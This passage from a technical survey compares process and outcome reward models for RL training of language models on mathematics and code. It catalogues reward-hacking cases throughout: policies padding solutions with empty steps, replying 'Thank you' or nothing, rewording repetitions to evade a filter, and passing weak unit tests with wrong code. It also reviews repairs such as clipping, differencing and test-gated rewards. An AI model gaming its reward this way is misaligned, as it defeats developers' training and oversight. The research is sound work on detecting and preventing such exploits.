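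The experiment therefore shows that a PRM's score can rise to its maximum without accuracy improving, but it doesn't show how much accuracy a competent policy would lose. In the PPO runs by Kim and colleagues, the same Qwen PRM gave the best result of ten reward models, though by a small margin. Tiwari and colleagues also didn't train a policy against an ORM under the same conditions, and an ORM might have failed just as badly on problems with almost no correct solutions to reward.

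### Step rewards computed from reference solutions

One experiment seems to point the other way. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with GRPO and compared a process reward, an outcome reward and mixtures of the two.

| Weight on process reward | Weight on outcome reward | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | No training | 33.13% |
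| 0 | 1 | 53.75% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.30% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.40% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.10% |
| 1 | 0 | 63.73% |

A program, not a PRM, computed the process reward by comparing the policy's steps with the calculations in the human-written reference solution. The reward was the share of steps that matched, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. There was no learned grader to exploit, and the reward could never exceed 1. The reward also partly reflected the outcome, because the last calculation in a reference solution normally gives the answer. The result suggests that more frequent feedback helps a very small policy learn, but it is not evidence that a PRM is a safe reward.

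Even this reward had side effects. On a sample of 45 questions, GPT-4o judged the reasoning valid in 22% of the process-only policy's solutions and 40% of the outcome-only policy's. The process-only solutions also differed from the reference length by 6.5 steps on average, compared with 3.6 for the outcome-only solutions. Even the longest reference solution in the test set, at 11 steps, allows only 5.5 extra steps before the penalty applies. Contrary to these results, the paper's abstract describes the process-only policy's reasoning as more valid and closer to the reference length.

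The ten-point gain in accuracy needs replication. Palandye and colleagues ran each condition once, and the dip at a process weight of 0.1 may reflect variation between runs. Havrilla and colleagues had tried a similar reward for matching steps in the reference solution, using much larger policies on the same dataset. Their two model sizes scored 43% and 50%, each one point lower than with the final-answer check alone. They suspected that the reward pushed the policies to copy the reference solutions too closely.

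### Why DeepSeek-R1 avoided learned rewards

The Chinese company DeepSeek used a learned reward in its 2024 work on mathematics but dropped it for reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1's reward for mathematics gave equal weight to the final-answer check and to format, such as putting the reasoning inside the right tags. The company excluded both outcome and process reward models because it had observed policies exploiting them in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes a lot of computation and complicates the training pipeline.

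DeepSeek had tried PRMs early in the project. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarizes its reasons for dropping them. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A PRM that is itself a model also "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and has to be retrained. "Inevitably" is stronger than the published experiments support, since some policies have improved against learned rewards without collapsing. But those experiments were far smaller than DeepSeek's, and longer training gives a policy more opportunity to find flaws in the reward model.

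Training on the final-answer check raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained purely by reinforcement learning, from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME. The policy was also much freer to move. The KL penalty had a weight of 0.001, compared with 0.04 in the 2024 work, and DeepSeek replaced the reference policy with the current one every 400 steps of the 10,400-step run, so the penalty never held the policy near its starting point. This would be risky with a learned reward, whose errors tend to grow as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. The final-answer check remains accurate about answers however far the policy moves, but it still rewards unsound solutions that reach the correct answer.

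DeepSeek used learned reward models for general requests, which have no answer key. These models judged helpfulness and safety from the response without scoring individual reasoning steps. The last stage of training ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the final 400 because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. Reward hacking, which had led DeepSeek to reject PRMs for mathematics, therefore also occurred with rewards for whole responses.

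## Process rewards designed to resist exploitation in training

A policy rewarded with the sum of its PRM step scores can raise its reward without limit by adding steps. To prevent this, researchers have tried changing how step scores are converted into rewards and changing the reward model itself.

To compare the designs, suppose a policy solves a problem in five good steps, which the PRM scores 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93, and then writes 100 empty steps such as "done", which score 0.15 each. If the reward is the sum of the step scores, the solution gets 4.78 without the padding and 19.78 with it.

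### Clipping and differencing

Gao and colleagues, whose policy had learned to pad its solutions this way, proposed two repairs. One, *clipping*, replaces each score r with min(r − η, 0), where η is a threshold. No step can earn a positive reward, and any step that scores below the threshold lowers the total. With an illustrative threshold of 0.9, the five good steps earn 0 and each empty step earns −0.75, so the padded solution earns −75. The policy is still not penalized for adding an unnecessary step that scores 0.95, but it no longer gains by doing so.

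*Differencing* gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The last step earns nothing, because the final-answer reward already covers it, and the step before it keeps its full score. For the five-step solution, the total is

(0.98 − 0.97) + (0.97 − 0.96) + (0.96 − 0.94) + 0.94 = 0.98.

Everything cancels except the first score, so the padded solution also earns 0.98.

The training algorithm credits each step only with the rewards from that step onward, so the total doesn't fully describe the incentive. Under differencing, those rewards add up to the step's own score. Reward can no longer accumulate across steps, but training may still favor an idle line scored 0.95 over a difficult, necessary step scored 0.7. In these experiments, a final-answer reward worth 5 points works against that bias.

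The table shows accuracy on MATH for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct after five epochs of training.

| Reward | Single answer | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Final-answer check only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| With clipped PRM scores | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| With differenced PRM scores | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| With both | 31.44% | 28.20% |

The best single-answer accuracy is 0.86 points higher than with the final-answer check alone. This is a difference of 43 problems out of 5,000, which could be chance. Across six policies with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, using both repairs raised single-answer accuracy by 0.4 points on average but lowered it for one policy. Accuracy on random samples rose for all six, by 1.2 points on average, while coverage with 16 samples barely changed. The PRM seems to have made the policies slightly more consistent without helping them solve new problems.

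The evidence for stability is stronger. All three repaired rewards lasted for five epochs, unlike the unmodified and normalized versions.

Simpler fixes did worse when Gao and colleagues added repetition to existing solutions. Averaging the step scores gives the padded example only 0.19, but the five good steps average 0.956, so repeating a closing sentence that scores 0.98 would raise their average. A fixed penalty per step also failed to stop some kinds of repetition from increasing the reward.

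### Crediting only the worst step

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) bases the reward on the lowest step score. The return, or total reward from a given step onward, equals that minimum for every step up to and including the worst one, and zero for later steps. The five-step solution earns 0.93 and the padded one 0.15.

Summing step scores causes trouble even without padding, as one wrong solution from their training runs shows. The solution had three planning steps followed by six working steps. Summing gave the planning steps returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82 and every working step a negative return, so training would have taught the policy to plan more and solve less. Under the minimum-based rule, all nine returns were slightly negative, and the first incorrect step had the lowest.

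Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and used it to train three policies on about 8,000 MATH problems. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks. For the last column, the policy also received final-answer rewards on a random tenth of the problems.

| Policy | Before | Final-answer check only | PRM only | PRM and a tenth of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
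| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

The 53.3% depends heavily on one benchmark, a set of 40 problems from the 2023 AMC, on which this policy solved nine more than the policy trained on final answers alone. Without that benchmark, its lead shrinks from 5 points to 0.6. The other two policies' leads stay above 3 points without it, so the combination does appear to help.

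These figures come from the best saved version of each policy, so they don't show what happened later in training. With summed scores, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, whether or not the reward included final answers. With the minimum-based PRM reward alone, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps, but at step 270 the reward rose sharply while accuracy fell. This happened in every run that used only the PRM.

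The policy had learned to reply "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. A minimum can't prevent this, as the empty-sentence policy of Tiwari and colleagues also showed. The PRM grades each step without seeing what follows, so its score can't reflect that the reply ends there.

Adding a tenth of the final answers kept training stable, but Qwen2.5-7B still collapsed at step 365 when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards. It had begun to write long, repetitive solutions that still passed the final-answer check, and its accuracy crashed within five updates. When they gave repetitive solutions no reward, the model switched to repeating itself in near-synonyms, which their repetition test missed.

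The policy also exploited the way the algorithm calculated the baseline, which is the average it subtracts from each reward. One method of calculating it penalized solutions with more steps, so the policy stopped writing the blank lines that the system used to separate steps and put its whole solution into one very long step.

### Rewarding progress

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) reward each step by how much it changes the chance of success. They estimate this chance with a second policy, the *prover*, which tries to finish the solution from before and after the step. The reward is the prover's success rate after the step minus its rate before. A step that only restates the problem doesn't change the success rate, so its reward is about zero.

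Suppose the prover solves the example problem half the time from scratch, and the PRM's scores estimate its chances after each step. The five good steps then earn 0.93 − 0.50 = 0.43 in total, and the padded solution earns 0.15 − 0.50 = −0.35. The total depends on the final score because this rule subtracts the previous score at each step. Under differencing, which subtracts the next score instead, only the first score remains in the total.

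The prover has to differ from the policy being trained. Setlur and colleagues show that using the policy itself to measure progress produces the same updates as the final-answer reward alone, because standard algorithms already estimate progress under the policy. Very strong and very weak provers don't help either, because a very strong one succeeds after both good and bad steps and a very weak one fails after both.

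One way to get a suitable prover is to give the policy several attempts and count a success if any is right. If a step raises the policy's chance of success from 5% to 10%, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds rises from 19% to 34%, which is a much clearer signal. With 100 attempts, it rises only from 99.4% to almost 100%, so the signal nearly disappears.

In practice, a trained model predicts the prover's progress, and the policy receives this prediction in addition to its final-answer reward. With Gemma 2 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, Setlur and colleagues report more than 6% higher accuracy than with outcome rewards alone, using a fifth to a sixth as many samples. Search guided by the progress model was more than 8% more accurate than ranking complete solutions with an ORM. These gains are far larger than those from clipping and differencing, but they don't show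 how long the learned reward stays reliable. A policy could still find useless steps that the model scores as progress.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Progress rewards draw on *reward shaping*, in which extra rewards guide a learner towards a goal. Some forms of shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026) adapted two of these forms to PRMs in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*.

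The simpler method subtracts a solution's average step score from each of its step scores. The process rewards then add up to zero for every solution, padded or not, so only the final-answer reward can make one solution's total higher than another's. The second method adjusts the scores only as much as needed to keep every wrong solution's total below the totals of the right ones.

The first guarantee concerns the total for a complete solution. If the algorithm credits a step only with later rewards, adding an idle line that scores above the average still looks beneficial. The incentive is small, though, because adding any number of idle lines scored 0.98 to the five good steps would gain the policy less than 0.12 in total.

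Forbes and colleagues tested the rewards on about 84,000 existing solutions to multiple-choice questions, each with step labels of 1 or −1. When they summed the labels and added the final-answer reward, 44.8% of the solutions were correct but earned less than another solution to the same question. Differencing cut this to 0.6%, but 13.5% of the solutions were wrong and earned the highest total for their question. The two new methods reduced both figures to zero. Since differencing rarely gave a correct solution less than the highest total, most of the wrong solutions that earned the highest total probably came from questions for which the dataset had no correct solution.

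The zeros confirm the mathematics, but Forbes and colleagues did not train a policy, so it is unknown whether a policy would still learn anything from the adjusted scores beyond what it learns from the final-answer reward.

### Tying each step to the outcome

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, redefine what the reward model predicts. For each step t, it estimates h(t), the chance that this step puts the right answer out of reach, given that no earlier step has done so. The reward for the step is log(1 − h(t)), which is never positive. The rewards add up to the logarithm of

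(1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T)),

the predicted probability that a solution with T steps is right. If the scores in the example are the values of 1 − h, the five good steps earn −0.23, which corresponds to a probability of 80%. The padded solution earns about −190.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained this model on the Math-Shepherd data. They kept the outcome labels the same and varied how many of the wrong solutions came with the location of the first error. The table gives best-of-n accuracy on MATH500 with solutions from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

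| Share with the first error marked | n = 8 | n = 32 | n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.0% | 41.6% | 38.2% |
| 10% | 52.4% | 50.6% | 47.6% |
| 50% | 54.4% | 57.2% | 55.0% |
| 100% | 53.0% | 56.6% | 56.6% |

Accuracy fell by almost nine points between 8 and 128 samples when the reward model was trained without error locations, but rose when it was trained with all of them. Because little else varied, this is unusually direct evidence that step labels can protect against overoptimization. However, the comparison exaggerates their advantage over ordinary outcome supervision. This design provides little information for identifying the incorrect step when errors are unmarked, and accuracy with a standard ORM trained on the same data fell only from 51.6% to 49.2%.

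In reinforcement learning without a final-answer reward, policies trained on an ordinary PRM began to repeat themselves, and their accuracy fell as the reward rose. The conditional reward avoided both problems. A Qwen2.5-Math-7B policy trained with it averaged 48.5% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.7% for one trained on final answers. Much of that gap comes from two AIME exams of 30 problems each. On the three largest benchmarks, the lead is 1.4 points.

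### What an empty reply earns

All these designs prevent a policy from gaining reward by adding low-scored padding, but a policy can also exploit the reward by writing nothing of substance. Suppose it writes two polite lines that score 0.98 each and then stops. The table compares the total process reward for this response with that of the five-step solution, taking the scores at face value and using the same threshold and starting chance as before.

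| Design | Five good steps | With 100 empty steps | Two polite lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.78 | 19.78 | 1.96 |
| Clipping | 0 | −75 | 0 |
| Differencing | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Clipping, then differencing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| Progress | 0.43 | −0.35 | 0.48 |
| Average subtracted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional | −0.23 | −190 | −0.04 |

Of these designs, only the sum favours the real solution over the polite lines, but it is also the one that rewards padding. An accurate measure of progress would also favour the real solution, because a polite line leaves the prover's chances at 50% and should earn nothing. The other designs need a final-answer reward to make solving the problem worthwhile. Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained a policy that did well without one, so policies don't always learn to exploit this loophole, but the formula still allows it.

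### Retraining the reward model during training

Developers can retrain a reward model on new solutions so that it keeps up with a changing policy, but human step labels are too slow to collect during training, and rollout labels require many extra samples. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called PRIME that avoids both kinds of label.

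PRIME uses an *implicit PRM*, a design from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). The reward model is itself a language model, and its reward for a token is

β · log(probability under the reward model / probability under a fixed reference model).

The token rewards add up to a score for the whole solution, and training raises this score for right answers and lowers it for wrong ones. The reward model therefore needs only outcome labels, which the final-answer check already supplies. Each round, the policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems, the check labels them, the reward model trains on the labels, and the policy then trains on both the token rewards and the final-answer reward.

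If the reward model assigns the example solution a 95% probability of being correct, the token rewards add up to log(0.95/0.05) = 2.9, with or without padding. Empty steps can raise the total only by raising that probability. The next update lowers the scores of padded solutions that turn out to be wrong, but the labels do nothing to discourage padding in correct ones.

Cui and colleagues compared a frozen implicit PRM with retrained versions. The frozen PRM was accurate at first but became steadily worse at distinguishing the policy's correct solutions from its incorrect ones, while the retrained versions improved. After 240 training steps, the PRIME policy averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for a policy trained on final answers alone. The PRIME run, one of the longer ones with a learned step reward, continued to 592 steps and reached 43.9%, but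 the comparison run stopped at 240.

Other groups found a smaller advantage. The PRIME policy scored 0.6 points higher on average than the policy that Cheng and colleagues trained on final answers, and 0.9 points higher in the comparison by Zhang, Shan and colleagues, though the training data differed. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points to a possible weakness in the design. PRIME's reward model learns to score complete solutions, but PRIME uses it to score unfinished ones. The total score for a solution can be accurate even if the model assigns credit to the wrong tokens.

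### Correcting biases in the reward model

Other repairs target specific errors in a PRM's judgment. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trace one such error to unbalanced training data. In PRM800K, 73% of the steps are correct although only 14% of the solutions are, so a PRM can do well in training by approving most steps. On PRMBench, a test of error detection, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM approved 95% of the correct steps but also 69% of the incorrect ones.

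PRISM trains the process reward model (PRM) on pairs of possible next steps for the same partial solution, one right and one wrong, and rewards it for scoring the right one higher. PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs. Most of the other 194,000 or so use a later step from the same solution as the wrong next step, since it comes too early. Training on these pairs cut the false-positive rate from 69% to 47%. It may also teach the PRM to penalize a capable policy for legitimately skipping a step.

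Agrawal and colleagues report that policies trained with PRISM were also more accurate. But almost half of the incorrect steps in PRMBench still passed, and these are fixed examples, not steps that a policy has learned to write because they score well. Better scoring also doesn't make it safe to sum step scores, since even low positive scores add up.

In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) try to remove the influence of style on a PRM's scores without retraining it. In one of their examples, a PRM gave 0.973 to a step claiming that x is at least 5 and at most −5. They use sparse autoencoders to find internal features that are more active on such overrated steps than on normal ones. Their method then estimates a step's score with such a feature present and with it absent, and averages the two. If a step scored 0.98 with the feature and 0.40 without it, its corrected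 score would be 0.69.

The correction reduced reward hacking and improved accuracy in beam search on GSM8K and MATH. Song and colleagues did not train a policy against the corrected scores. Training would be a harder test because the method removes only features that researchers have already found, and a policy could learn to trigger other features.

### Proof graders that are themselves checked

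DeepSeek had dropped learned rewards for mathematics in DeepSeek-R1 and used a program to check final answers, but proofs have no final answer to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a language model to list a proof's flaws and then score the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. Because the score applies to the whole proof, padding the proof can't push the reward above 1.

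DeepSeekMath-V2 first trained a proof grader to match experts' scores. The grader could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing flaws to justify it. DeepSeekMath-V2 therefore trained a second model to check whether the listed flaws were real and supported the score, and multiplied the grader's reward by this assessment. The average quality of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of scoring accuracy. However, the second model supplied those quality ratings, so the grader was evaluated by the same model that had helped determine its training reward.

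The policy must also assess its own proof. Its reward is

0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its self-assessment).

A policy that presents a worthless proof as perfect receives a reward of 0, while one that reports the flaws receives up to 0.24. A sound proof with an accurate assessment receives 1. As long as the graders are right, overstating a proof's quality therefore never increases the reward.

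Shao and colleagues retrained the grader in every iteration so that it kept up with the policy. They had it analyse each new proof many times and used a second type of check to filter out flaws it had invented. In the last two iterations, this process replaced human labelling entirely.

Human experts then graded the final model's best proofs, which it had found through a large search guided by its own grading. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Its proofs for the fully solved problems had also passed all 64 of its own checks. Even after several rounds of training and strong selection with a learned reward, the model therefore produced proofs that experts accepted. The experts' competition grades cover only the final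 model, so they can't show whether the grader's scores became a less accurate measure of proof quality during training.

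## Code: unit tests and learned reward models

Developers judge a program by running it, because it has no final answer to compare with an answer key. A unit test runs the program on a chosen input and checks the output, and a program usually counts as successful if it passes every test. A wrong program can still pass if no test covers the inputs on which it fails. For example, one task in HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems, asks for the positive numbers in a list. One language model's solution converted the numbers to integers first. It passed the original tests, which contained only integers, but failed later tests that included decimals.

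An experiment can use a small set of tests as an imperfect grader and a much larger hidden set to measure true success. Using the same set for both would count every accepted program as correct and hide the grader's mistakes.

### Repeated attempts against weak tests

Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP, another benchmark of simple Python tasks, as the grader. They then used the extended suites, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, to check which of the accepted programs were correct. For each model, they sampled at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. In this design, a correct program always passes the original tests, so the grader's only errors are false positives.

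Across several families of models, the share of accepted programs that failed the extended tests rose almost linearly as a model's single-sample accuracy fell. For many of the weaker models, accepted programs were right less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so the accept-or-reject ceiling kept them below GPT-4o however many attempts they made. A subset of tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect, which suggests that better tests for those tasks would raise the ceiling considerably.

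A second experiment penalized false positives. The system tried up to K times per HumanEval task and stopped at the first program that passed the tests. A correct program earned 1 point, a task with no accepted program scored zero, and the penalty for a wrong program was set at 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points. The best K was often below 10. With a 4-point penalty, it was 5 or less for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models, and at high enough penalties it was best not to try at all. At low penalties, the Code Llama models and Cohere's Command models gained from many more attempts, but Stroebl and colleagues could not identify why.

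An extra attempt affects only the tasks on which no program has passed yet, so it can add a success but never undo one. The curve therefore bends only when wrong programs are penalized. With a penalty of c, another attempt is worth making only if the programs that pass at that point are right more than c/(c + 1) of the time, which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 80% for 4 and 89% for 8. Programs accepted on later attempts often fall short of that threshold, because mostly hard tasks remain by then. This differs from the decline that Cobbe and colleagues measured beyond 400 samples, because here the number of right programs never falls.

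### What counts as a step

Written mathematics divides naturally into steps, but a line of code often means little by itself, and a long program can have hundreds of lines. Instead of scoring each line, researchers have tried scoring whole functions, the reasoning a model writes before its code, or complete drafts in a series of revisions.

A half-written program usually can't be tested, so running code doesn't directly provide objective labels for each step. In *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024) therefore cut a program off after a given line, sampled up to 20 completions from the policy, and labelled the opening correct if any completion passed all the tests. To save computation, they used binary search to find the first faulty line, which takes about seven checks for a 100-line program.

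These are hard rollout labels that use tests instead of a final-answer check, so a faulty opening can still be labeled "correct" if a completion repairs the fault or passes the tests despite being wrong. Dai and colleagues argue that wrong code is unlikely to pass several tests, and that checking intermediate steps is therefore less important than in mathematics. The false positives on HumanEval and MBPP show that this depends on how good the tests are.

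In *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) labelled lines using only complete programs. They took a correct program, had a language model rewrite one line, and ran the result. The line got a positive label if the program still passed its tests and a negative one if it didn't. This comes closer to measuring whether the line is correct, because no later code can be written to make up for a mistake. However, it can reject a line that would work in a differently designed program. MBPP's own tests missed some of the errors, so Ye and colleagues added more tests.

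Compilers and linters (programs that flag suspicious code) can give feedback on individual lines without a learned grader. *BoT-GRPO* (2026) uses both, along with a language-model judge, to penalize individual lines of web code. A compiler can locate a syntax error exactly, but it can't determine whether a valid line helps solve the problem.

### Best-of-n with learned code graders

*FunPRM* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison of ORMs and PRMs for code. Its PRM treats each function as a step and averages the step scores. Training starts from rollout labels and adjusts them so that a PRM trained on them better predicts whether finished programs pass their tests. The table shows results on 131 LiveCodeBench competition problems, with eight programs per problem from OpenAI's o4-mini.

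| Grader | Unit scored | Hard problems (61) | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (single sample) | None | 57.4% | 77.1% |
| ORM | Whole program | 62.3% | 79.4% |
| Skywork-PRM | Line | 59.8% | 78.1% |
| FunPRM | Function | 63.9% | 80.9% |

The function-level PRM solved two more problems than the ORM, and the ORM solved about two more than the line-level PRM. These gaps are too small to rank the three reward models.

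Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, trained one 72-billion-parameter PRM on mathematics and another on code, then used both to select programs. The table gives accuracy in percent on two of their four benchmarks.

| Policy | n | LiveCodeBench: single sample | Math PRM | Code PRM | BigCodeBench: single sample | Math PRM | Code PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
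| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 8 | 14.2 | 22.6 | 18.7 | 49.0 | 54.2 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 8 | 25.8 | 30.3 | 29.7 | 57.5 | 60.1 | 60.1 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 4 | 36.1 | 41.9 | 41.9 | 54.3 | 54.2 | 53.1 |

Across all four benchmarks, the mathematics PRM did better than the code PRM in eight of twelve comparisons and tied in two. Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that PRMs give high scores to similar patterns of reasoning in both subjects, such as reconsidering earlier work. That would explain why the mathematics PRM transfers to code, but a policy could also exploit a PRM that rewards the appearance of careful reasoning. With QwQ, an early reasoning model, both PRMs did slightly worse than a single sample on BigCodeBench but helped on the other three benchmarks.

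Reward models that score whole programs can also help. *ACECODER* (2025) trained one on pairs of programs with different test pass rates. Using it to select the best of 32 samples raised average accuracy by about 10 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 5 points for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

All of these results use 4 to 32 samples, far fewer than the 400 at which accuracy peaked on GSM8K, and a result at a single n can't show whether accuracy starts to fall as n grows. The only clear decline comes from a search experiment in *Reasoning Through Execution* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2024). A 7-billion-parameter policy repeatedly wrote and revised programs for 162 difficult problems, while a grader selected which drafts to develop further. The table shows the percentage of problems solved as the number of model calls grew.

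| Grader | 20 calls | 50 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM trained on 13,644 GPT-4o labels | 44.4 | 37.0 | 35.8 |
| PRM trained on 836 human-checked steps | 40.7 | 38.3 | 42.0 |
| Test results and the policy's own critique | 48.4 | 55.6 | 64.2 |

With the first PRM, the search solved about 14 fewer problems at 100 calls than at 20. This looks like overoptimization, but the test set is small, and chance could account for much of the drop. The third grading method needed no reward-model training. The policy wrote its own tests, ran each draft against them and critiqued the results. When Yu, Gu and colleagues removed the execution results in a separate experiment, accuracy fell from 59.9% to 43.8%. Their line-by-line methods reached at most 38.3%. Running complete drafts thus gave better guidance than scoring individual lines, although the trained PRMs had little training data.

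No known study compares how the performance of ORMs and PRMs for code changes as n grows. There is somewhat more evidence from reinforcement learning, because several groups have trained policies long enough to see them exploit a reward.

### Line-level rewards in training

Dai and colleagues added a line-level PRM's scores to a reward of 1 for passing all the tests, and trained two policies with PPO. As in mathematics, a policy could raise its reward by writing extra lines. They divided the PRM's total by the number of lines to remove the reward for length, but a policy could still gain reward by writing comments, which are easier to write than correct code. To prevent this, they gave comments a training label of zero.

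They also kept the PRM's weight low, at 0.25 for programs that failed the tests and 0.025 for those that passed. The average line score lies between −1 and 1, so even if the PRM scores lines wrongly, a failing program earns at most 0.25 and a passing one at least 0.975.

With these precautions, the PRM helped modestly. The table shows accuracy on 612 LiveCodeBench problems. In the last two rows, the PRM also initialized PPO's value function, which estimates future reward.

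| Use of the PRM | Qwen2.5-7B | Doubao-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None (tests only) | 27.5% | 28.2% |
| Line rewards | 28.5% | 28.9% |
| Value function | 29.6% | 28.2% |
| Both | 30.1% | 29.8% |

For Qwen, most of the gain came from using the PRM for the value function. This use is also safer because it helps the algorithm assign credit without changing what it rewards. The PRM's training data mattered as much. Doubao-Lite scored 26.9% with a PRM trained on all the collected programs, below the policy trained on tests alone. It scored 29.8% with a PRM trained only on failed programs with an opening that the policy could complete correctly.

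Ye and colleagues compared a line-level PRM with several outcome-based rewards, using PPO to train a policy with 770 million parameters. On their MBPP test set of 100 problems, the ORM trained on the same data as the PRM gave the best single-sample accuracy, 20.1% against 18.7% for the PRM and 18.0% before reinforcement learning. But the ORM lowered coverage with 80 samples from 60.3% to 57.9%, while the PRM raised it to 63.8%. Ye and colleagues suspect that the ORM was strongly biased towards the faulty code in its training data and so misjudged some correct programs.

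This is the most direct comparison of the two kinds of reward in training on code, and the PRM had better coverage. It doesn't show overoptimization, because coverage wasn't measured at different stages of training. The drop in coverage also amounts to only about two problems, and it did not recur on HumanEval, where the ORM raised coverage with 100 samples from 38.0% to 40.1%.

### Rewarding reasoning only when the program works

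In *ReCode*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewarded the reasoning that a policy writes before its program. They had a language model write a piece of reasoning, an improved version and a deliberately flawed version, then trained a reward model to prefer the better of each pair. The reward model scores the reasoning as a whole, from 0 to 1, so it is not strictly a PRM.

When they added this score to the rewards for correct format and passing tests, the score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 training steps while accuracy stagnated. This was easy because a well-formatted program that failed the tests could earn 2 points with highly rated reasoning, as many as a working program whose reasoning scored zero.

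The remedy was a gate that added the reasoning score only if the program passed every test. A failing program could then earn at most 1 point, while a well-formatted working program earned between 2 and 3. With the gate, the reasoning score rose gradually instead of saturating, and accuracy kept improving. Multiplying the reasoning score by the share of tests passed worked less well than the gate but better than adding the score regardless of test results.

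With the gate, a 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 58.5% on a set of coding benchmarks, compared with 54.9% for training on tests and format alone. On 219 pairs of good and flawed reasoning, the reward model scored the better one higher only 62.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A gate can make even a weak reward model useful, because the model's mistakes only affect the ranking of programs that pass the tests. But a wrong program that passes the tests still receives the full reward.

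The same method, gated on the final answer, raised average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks from 48.0% to 51.5%. Solving two more AIME problems accounts for almost two thirds of that gain, and accuracy on MATH500 did not change.

### Training without running the program

Removing tests from the reward is riskier. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) rewarded policies for certainty in their own output. Under one such reward, LiveCodeBench accuracy fell to 9.3% by step 200, whereas training with test-based rewards had reached 15.4% by step 100. The policies rewarded for certainty learned to cut their answers short.

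In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained policies on the scores of reward models that grade whole programs. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks after GRPO training on 24,000 problems.

| Reward | 8B policy | 14B policy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.0% | 31.8% |
| Unit tests | 37.0% | 39.1% |
| SkyworkRM (general-purpose) | 29.3% | 35.1% |
| AceCodeRM (code) | 33.2% | 38.2% |
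| CodeScaler (code) | 38.6% | 43.4% |

The two older reward models improved the policies, but less than unit tests did. In a longer run with 44,000 problems, training with SkyworkRM as the reward collapsed, so scoring whole programs is not enough to make a learned reward safe.

CodeScaler did better than the tests, and several precautions may explain why. Zhu and colleagues trained it on programs from a policy that was itself undergoing reinforcement learning, so the training data included the kinds of mistakes such a policy makes. They also included correct programs for the wrong problem as negative examples, which should make the model less likely to ignore the question, a flaw Tiwari and colleagues found in a mathematics PRM. During training, any response without a single, syntactically valid program received zero reward, and a transformation of the scores kept the reward for every valid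 program above zero.

These checks rule out broken code but not valid code that does the wrong thing. CodeScaler's training labels also came from unit tests, so the reward model can miss the same errors the tests missed, even though the policy's programs never run during training.
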